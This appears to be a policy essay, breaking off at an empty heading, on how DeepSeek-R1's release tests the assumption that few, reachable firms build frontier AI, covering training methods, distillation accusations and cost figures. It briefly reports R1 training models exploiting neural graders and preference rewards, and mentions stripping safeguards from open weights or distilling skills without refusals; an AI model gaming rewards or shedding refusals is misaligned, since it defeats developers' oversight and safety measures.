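# The DeepSeek-R1 release as a test of the assumption that frontier AI has few developers

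## The few-developers assumption and the January 2025 release

DeepSeek-R1 is an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best publicly available American model on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. Much of the commentary that followed concerned America's technological leadership and its controls on chip exports, but the release also bears on a premise of AI regulation. Many proposals put duties on the developers of frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given date. These proposals rest on the few-developers assumption, which is that frontier models come from a handful of firms that are all within a regulator's reach and control access to what they build.

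### Why regulators look to developers

Most rules on technology govern its use. In *A pro innovation approach to AI regulation government response* (2024), the UK government kept to that approach for the large majority of AI systems, reasoning that risk depends on where and how people use them. It considered an exception for the most capable general-purpose models and illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool runs on a model that a foreign company trained on biased employment records, and a well-qualified applicant does not get the job. Under equality law it is hard to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable, although the firm may be unable to find the flaw, let alone fix it.

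Copying adds to the problem. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a large data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one finished copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Once copies circulate, a regulator is unlikely to find every computer that runs one, and criminals and hostile states have the least reason to fear its penalties. Monitoring only the largest or most sensitive uses would not be enough, since a single user could obtain the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and post it online. The paper concludes that rules on deployment need to be combined with rules on development. The developer is the only party a regulator can require to test a model before it spreads.

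To act that early, a regulator needs something it can measure early. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25, the European Union's compute threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties or presumes risk. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it from outside. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler recommended it only as a first filter, because compute is a crude proxy for danger and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.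 They expected this reduction to be gradual.

The supply of chips narrows the field further. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Each of these stages in the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few actors that regulating them governs everything downstream. Sastry and colleagues put the number of frontier developers higher, but still only in the tens.

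### What the assumption contains

The assumption joins three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Few firms can build a frontier model.
- A regulator can reach those firms.
- Those firms control access to what they have built.

The number of firms that can build such a model depends on know-how, money and chips. Whether a regulator can reach those firms depends on law and geography, because even one of only five such companies in the world might have no office or assets in the regulator's jurisdiction. Whether a developer keeps control of its model depends on its security and on whether it wants to keep control.

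Advocates of regulation stated the assumption openly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he expected "a relatively small number of providers" at the leading edge because of the resources required, and that he saw some benefit in having fewer companies to watch (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, 2023). He favoured licensing the most powerful systems, said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to define them, and wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Gary Marcus, another witness, warned that such rules might keep small competitors out. The hearing also covered China as the rival that would gain if regulation slowed American industry, but that exchange did not address what an American licence could do about a Chinese model that Americans were free to download.

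Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller scheme of safety standards, reporting duties and possible licences. Its authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote that their scheme "partly relies on an assumption" that highly capable models will take large resources to develop. If millions of actors could build one, they thought governments might do better to regulate use and prepare defences against misuse. This leaves out the intermediate case in which one more well-equipped firm can build such a model, in a country whose government has its own plans.

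By February 2024 the idea had entered official policy. The UK government proposed to aim any future binding rules at "the small number of developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems". It had already asked seven companies for their safety policies, and all seven had published them. It added that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to govern if more firms began building such systems. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) put the number of companies that international governance needed to cover at five to ten. Belfield argued from the trend in spending that by 2030 the largest training runs might require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise. Belfield also listed developments that would undo the argument, including "significant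 algorithmic improvements".

These documents from 2023 and 2024 record what regulators and their advisers took for granted at the time. They give reasons and figures for the number of firms, but much less on how far regulation would reach. Anderljung and colleagues worried that companies might move to countries with lighter rules, and suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever its developer is based. Sastry and colleagues said in a footnote that attempts to restrict access to information, such as algorithms, may handicap domestic and law-abiding actors without deterring foreign ones.

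Anderljung and colleagues treated the loss of control over access as a danger that regulation should reduce. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Other developers usually reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, and sometimes sooner. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model. So even Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed the scheme, thought that developers kept their lead and their secrets for only a limited time.

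### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek began in May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony, as an offshoot of High-Flyer, one of China's largest quantitative hedge funds, which use computer models to find profitable trades. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, noted that such funds have long worked with large AI systems and the hardware behind them, and that their skills carry over well to training frontier models (Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*). DeepSeek was therefore neither a technology giant nor a start-up without money, the two types of developer considered in the policy papers. By 2024 specialists already thought well of its models and its unusually detailed papers.

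In December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose language model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) lists more than a hundred research and engineering contributors, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to *AI's Emerging Paradox* (Rinehart, 2025), V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5.5 million, which excludes buying the chips and paying the staff.

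DeepSeek built V3 from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model is a neural network that has been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. The network learns a great deal about language and facts this way, but it needs further training to behave as its developer wants. A developer can build several finished models from one base model. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used V3-Base again for R1.

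R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had shown a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 and published little about the method. Ball's reconstruction of the method is simple. The developer gives a base model hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, lets it write at length, and rewards it for correct answers. With enough of this training, the model starts to check and correct its own steps without being programmed to. Many observers had supposed that OpenAI's technique put it years ahead of any foreign competitor, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1.

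DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, hours before Donald Trump's inauguration as president. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1. A week later, Ball judged that R1 equalled o1 or came close on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (a mathematics competition) and Codeforces (a programming contest). He said DeepSeek was the first company other than OpenAI to match o1 publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He also put the cost of running the largest version of R1 in the cloud at one twenty-seventh of o1's.

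For regulation, how DeepSeek released R1 matters as much as the model's scores. DeepSeek published the weights, the numbers a network learns in training that determine what it does. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model, because outsiders can use it only through a service the developer controls. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this for the copies that others hold. Anderljung and colleagues had advised developers to remain able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by delaying open release until the model appeared safe enough.

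DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. In the release note, it invited readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models, whose weights it also published. Some of these run on a good laptop, whereas the full R1 needs data-centre hardware. DeepSeek called the release fully open-source, but "open weights" is more exact because it withheld the training data. According to the Chinese press release, in the translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* (2025), DeepSeek launched the model and published its weights at the same time. Outsiders therefore had no trial period on a controlled service in which to find problems while DeepSeek could still withhold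 the weights.

DeepSeek deliberately gave up control of access to R1 on the day it released the model. The other two claims are harder to judge from the release alone.

The public reaction took about a week to build. On 21 January Trump, joined by Altman and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank, announced Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on computing infrastructure for OpenAI. By 26 January DeepSeek's chat app had become the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, just ahead of ChatGPT. On Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares heavily, and Nvidia's share price fell 17%. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) gives the loss in market value as about $589 billion. A fall of that size shows how much Nvidia's price depended on the belief that better AI would need ever more chips. It is weak evidence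 on whether that belief was wrong, since investors had the same few published numbers as everyone else.

### What commentators said R1 had refuted

On the day of the sell-off, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that DeepSeek's success challenged the assumption that cutting-edge AI work needs computing resources that only well-funded Western companies have. If a few million dollars was enough, then Russia, Iran or Pakistan might build advanced systems, and so in theory might a single billionaire who could hire the staff. Rinehart also suggested that American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, had backfired. The United States still controlled the supply of those chips, but its restrictions may have prompted inventions that made that control matter less. Rinehart allowed, however, that going beyond the current frontier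 might still take computing on a massive scale.

A day later, Ball wrote that people were asking whether the export controls had failed, whether large-scale compute had stopped mattering, whether DeepSeek was an instrument of Chinese espionage or propaganda, and whether America had lost its lead. His answer to all of these questions was "a decisive no". He argued that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score, but that they could limit how widely China ran AI across its economy, which takes far more chips than training a single model. He conceded, however, that the method behind reasoning models was an idea, and that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized".

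Rinehart and Ball were arguing mostly about chips and national advantage, so their conclusions apply only in part to the few-developers assumption. Adding DeepSeek still leaves few frontier developers, whether the earlier count was five to ten companies or some tens. Belfield's argument concerned the training runs of 2030, and a model that caught up with September 2024's o1 is little evidence about those. DeepSeek's location is a more serious problem for the assumption than the increase in number, because American regulators could have dealt with a new company in California as they do with the others there, but DeepSeek is in China.

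By the end of January 2025, people were making several distinct claims: that the know-how for building frontier models was no longer scarce, that such a model now cost only a few million dollars, that chip restrictions no longer held anyone back, and that the American lead had shrunk to months or disappeared. Little more than a week had passed since the release, and the case for each claim relied heavily on what DeepSeek had published about its own work.

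## How R1 was trained, and whether it drew on American models

DeepSeek described its method in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the know-how for building a frontier model was still scarce in January 2025. The base model took difficult engineering on a cluster of about two thousand chips, but the procedure for turning it into a reasoning model was fairly simple, and researchers elsewhere had a small version working within a week. OpenAI soon offered another explanation for R1, that DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of American models. If that is true, R1 is weaker evidence that a newcomer can reach the frontier on its own.

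### The base model

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or word fragment). It is a mixture of experts, meaning that much of the network consists of subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing roughly one-eighteenth of the arithmetic that a conventional network of its size would need. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

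If the router favours a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. Liu and colleagues added an adjustable bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, they lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones, which balanced the load with only a tiny penalty. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which save memory and time, and had the chips exchange data while calculating. By their account, they never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during the run.

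Few of the underlying ideas were secret. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written for the UK's Alan Turing Institute, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out that Google had used a mixture of experts for machine translation in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its own variant in January 2024. They conclude that V3's architecture built on earlier work. Making all these techniques work together on thousands of chips is harder for a newcomer, and harder to learn from a paper than an algorithm is. However, DeepSeek published V3's weights as well as the report, so others could use the model without having to do this themselves.

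### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning for an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company's researchers suspected human-written solutions would hold the model back, since people often leave out the steps in which they reflect on and check their work.

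DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's responses by fixed rules. For math problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The researchers did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning because they had found that, during long training, a model learns to exploit such a grader's mistakes. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

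The algorithm that turns these scores into learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of G responses, which receive rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of response i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a problem sixteen times, as R1-Zero did, and every response follows the format but only four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If twelve were right, the advantages would be 0.58 for a right response and −1.73 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore counts for more on a problem the model usually fails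 than on one it usually solves. If all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. To keep the updates stable, the algorithm stops rewarding changes in a response's probability beyond a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run.

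GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computing power than the standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a response will turn out, which is hard when the model may reverse itself halfway through a long chain of reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. A rival without GRPO could therefore also have trained a reasoning model, using more computing power.

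DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its responses grew longer, it increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

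DeepSeek had not taught the model this behaviour with examples, but the base model could already produce some correct solutions for the rewards to reinforce, because its training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Mercer and colleagues report that researchers had tried similar approaches two years earlier with much poorer results, and that the usual explanation is the quality of the base model. The arithmetic of GRPO fits this explanation, since the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if the base model never finds a right answer.

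### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read and did poorly at tasks such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and put it through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which it called cold-start data. R1-Zero supplied the raw solutions. DeepSeek kept the correct and legible ones, and V3 and human annotators helped to put them into a conversational style.
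2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, which DeepSeek sampled from the model that stage 2 had produced. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the data it had used to fine-tune V3.
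4. It applied reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps, with fixed rules for checkable problems and neural networks as graders of helpfulness and harmlessness. It used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table below, IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model.

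| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in competition mathematics, and it scored higher on graduate-level science questions, with 75.8% against R1's 71.5%. The later training stages improved programming, but mainly they made it a model people would want to use.

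DeepSeek said the method requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. The need for a reliable check limits the method. The researchers said they had no dependable automatic score for writing, and that slow tests had kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to software engineering, where R1 was little better than V3.

### Copies and replications

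DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on R1's data. Mercer and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version outperformed o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on math and coding tasks. They also report that distillation improved small models more than the same reinforcement learning did. So a developer with a modest base model gains most by distilling from a stronger model, which is one reason people found OpenAI's accusation easy to believe.

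DeepSeek also distilled between its own large models. Liu and colleagues state that V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability from an early R1-series model, and R1 later reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. Any outside data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3 could therefore have reached R1.

The first replication came five days after R1's release. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with about one-hundredth of V3-Base's parameters. They applied reinforcement learning directly, as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero, using PPO and about 8,000 problems. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH, a set of school and competition problems. Its responses grew longer and began to include reflection on earlier steps, as R1-Zero's had. An earlier system with comparable results had used more than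 fifty times the data. The experiment showed that the method works outside DeepSeek and that a university group can run it. It did not produce a frontier model, since the AIME score was less than half of R1-Zero's.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, began a larger project to rebuild the whole pipeline, including the data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. By September 2025 Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper for the journal *Nature*, thought various laboratories' attempts had largely settled the matter. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, he says the evidence is "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can give very high performance. In the same article, Huan Sun of Ohio State University says R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

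Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day as R1. It also trained the model with reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 77.5% on AIME. Moonshot cannot have copied DeepSeek's training method, which DeepSeek had only just published. At least two Chinese companies therefore knew how to get similar results before DeepSeek published, within about four months of o1's appearance.

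After DeepSeek published the recipe, any group with a decent base model, a stock of checkable problems and some chips could add reasoning to the model, and many did. Far fewer could build a base model as good as V3-Base. The rest could download it, but a developer that depends on other companies' weights can only start from the best model that someone has published. The release therefore greatly increased the number of developers working a little behind the frontier, but had much less effect on the number able to advance it. The first group still matters to regulators, because models behind the frontier can also be dangerous.

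### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. In early February, Mercer and colleagues noted that no analysis or confirmation had followed.

The practice was known in China by then. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. DeepSeek could have done the same. But OpenAI did not let users see o1's full reasoning, so a company could collect o1's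 answers but not the kind of long reasoning that R1 learned to write.

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper and DeepSeek's exchanges with the referees. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Neither Sun nor Tunstall could check this without the training data. Sun found it as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought the recipe was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples.

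The denial covers only reasoning examples and OpenAI, leaving open whether V3's other fine-tuning data contained responses from American models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the company trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The same is true of most models trained on recent web pages.

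R1-Zero is the best argument on DeepSeek's side. Its training included no fine-tuning, so DeepSeek had no stage at which to give it American solutions to imitate, but it still came within two percentage points of R1 on AIME. For R1 itself, DeepSeek says its own models produced the reasoning examples. All this depends on DeepSeek's description being honest, but the description is credible because the same procedure had the same kind of effect when others replicated it. The replications cannot show what went into the base model. If American outputs did matter to R1, it was most likely through V3-Base or the examples of writing and general conversation.

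The American government made its most specific accusation in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory says that DeepSeek had run an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. It also says that the low training cost DeepSeek quoted is misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of these data.

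The advisory names twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This list is poor evidence about the version of R1 released in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and perhaps also the model listed as GPT-4 Mini. But Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after even the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 in the spring of 2025, and the agencies may also have meant those.

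The list does not include o1, the model that R1 matched. Most of the skills that DeepSeek allegedly extracted, such as legal work, question answering, creative writing and tool use, would also fit the 200,000 general examples in R1's fine-tuning data better than its mathematics. The agencies' published evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek used American models in 2025 more strongly than the claim that R1's reasoning came from those models. They may have stronger evidence that they have not published.

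### The evidence about later models

The accusations against later Chinese models are more detailed. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its allegations in a letter to American lawmakers in February 2026. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of illicitly extracting the capabilities of its Claude models. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* identifies the other two as MiniMax and Moonshot, and reports that Anthropic counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges among the three. That volume was large enough to matter, since it is about twenty times the number of examples in R1's entire fine-tuning set. The total does not show DeepSeek's share or what any of the companies did with the material.

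The White House also made the accusation on 23 April 2026. According to O'Brien, a memorandum by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were deliberately distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. Kratsios also conceded that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, argues that the scale of the campaigns showed that Chinese companies found distillation valuable, but that the public record did not yet show how central it was to any one of them. The debate had so far rested on disclosures by the American companies that were the alleged victims.

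The government then began to name particular models. In July, Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3. The September advisory repeated this accusation, said that Moonshot had used GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2, and also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that MiniMax had distilled reasoning and software skills from several Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2. The claims about Moonshot and MiniMax are still one side's assertions, but they identify both the models distilled and the models built with them, which the advisory does not do for R1.

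The Reuters review relies on what Chinese researchers and companies have written themselves, so it is better evidence that the practice is common. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents, from which a smaller model learned to organise such work. These are modest uses of American models to train small models in particular skills. They do not establish that a leading Chinese model gets most of its ability from American ones.

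The main disagreement is over how much distillation contributes. The advisory describes it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj, a commentator on AI law, argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation adds to the threat before restricting models because of it.

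DeepSeek's published work supports the two dissenters, at least for 2024 and early 2025. Distillation does not balance the load across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or keep a training run on two thousand chips stable, and nobody has suggested that DeepSeek learned to do either from OpenAI's models. Distillation may matter more for the models of 2026, because as leading models improve, their outputs become better training data and developers that are behind have more to gain from using them.

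### If followers need the leaders' outputs

If the American official is right and Chinese developers could not keep up without the outputs of American models, the few-developers assumption would be stronger than R1 made it appear. Only the leaders could advance the frontier on their own, and how closely everyone else followed would depend on them. Rules for the leaders would also have some effect abroad, because a law that delayed the release of an American model would delay the foreign developers that train on its outputs.

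American developers would struggle to stop others from distilling their models, because a company that sells access to a model has to show its customers the outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in an enormous haystack. Chinese companies are not supposed to have access to some of these services, but the September advisory describes a grey market of intermediaries that pass requests on and hide where they come from. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that no single company can solve this problem. It cites Anthropic's finding that MiniMax redirected its distillation efforts to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

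Blocking an account also doesn't remove the data a follower has already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. According to a research institute's analysis cited by Just Security, other Chinese laboratories adopt the extracted capabilities through published techniques and downloadable open-weight models. Those laboratories don't need accounts with American companies, so the companies can't cut them off.

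Dependence on the leaders would therefore strengthen one part of the assumption, because it would mean that few firms can build a frontier model independently. It would also weaken the idea that a developer can fully control access to what it has built. Even if the developer never published the weights, a follower could gain some of the model's capability by training on the answers it sells. An American law could require the developer to test its model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a follower could still learn the useful skills from those answers and leave out the refusals.

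If followers do not need the leaders' outputs, cutting off their access would achieve little, and the number of capable developers would depend on money and chips. R1 seems closer to this case. DeepSeek trained it to reason with a method that also worked for other developers, starting from a base model that DeepSeek had the skill to build. If OpenAI had blocked every Chinese user in 2024, R1 might have taken longer to develop and been somewhat less polished in general conversation, but DeepSeek would probably still have had a reasoning model to release.

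## What the training cost figures count, and which chips DeepSeek had

Know-how for building reasoning models was spreading in January 2025, but a shortage of money or chips could still have kept most developers away from the frontier. DeepSeek's published costs made money look like a small obstacle. It reported $5.576 million for V3 and, eight months after R1's release, $294,000 for R1. Both figures are believable, but they cover only the chip time of particular training runs. The company had probably spent at least several hundred million dollars in total. It also appears to have had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, most of which American rules had allowed Nvidia to sell.

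### The arithmetic behind the two figures

DeepSeek measures training in GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour) and converts them into dollars at an assumed rental price of $2. Liu and colleagues give this breakdown for V3:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
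| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The rental price is an assumption, but even at $4 per GPU hour the total training cost would be only $11.2 million.

DeepSeek stated that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to find out how much it contributes.) Much of the public discussion ignored this exclusion. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argues that the $5 million figure is a poor guide to what such models cost. It acknowledges DeepSeek's caveat in a note added after a reader raised it.

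The figure for R1 came with the *Nature* version of the paper in September 2025. According to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, R1 cost $294,000 and trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. These numbers do not fit together: 512 × 80 is 40,960 GPU hours, which at $2 an hour cost only about $82,000. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* accounts for the rest:

| Item | Chips × hours | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
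|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

More than two-thirds of the money went on the experimental R1-Zero. The news story had paired the running time of one item with the total cost of all three.

It also compared the $294,000 with Altman's 2023 remark that training a foundation model had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. That comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's figure covers only turning an existing base model into a reasoning model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that the figure excludes the much larger cost of V3. Together, the two cost $5.87 million, of which R1's share is 5%.

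### Are the figures too low?

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, checks the V3 figure by estimating how much computation a model of that size needs to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, and comparing this with the most that 2,048 H800s could do in 55 days. The training needed about 23% of that maximum. Epoch AI considers this unspectacular and, if anything, finds the number of GPU hours surprisingly high.

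This check depends partly on trusting DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the V3 figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he noted that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much data, pretraining would have cost about $11 million, far less than sceptics had in mind.

Epoch AI also estimated R1's cost before DeepSeek disclosed it, arriving at about $1 million. It was least certain about the number of responses in each step of reinforcement learning. It assumed 1,024 questions with 64 responses each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, but R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 responses each. Over the whole run, R1-Zero generated about one-hundredth as many responses as Epoch AI had assumed, but its reported cost was about one-fifth of the estimate. Each response therefore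 took roughly 69 seconds of one chip's time, compared with about 3.5 seconds in Epoch AI's estimate. Longer responses may explain part of the difference. The reported chip hours are not suspiciously low for the work that DeepSeek describes.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The article argued that the first version of the R1 paper left out the computing power used because disclosing it would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than its public account suggested. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips, a quarter of the V3 cluster. If that figure is correct, the article was wrong about R1's own training but may have been right about DeepSeek's total stock of chips.

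### What the figures leave out

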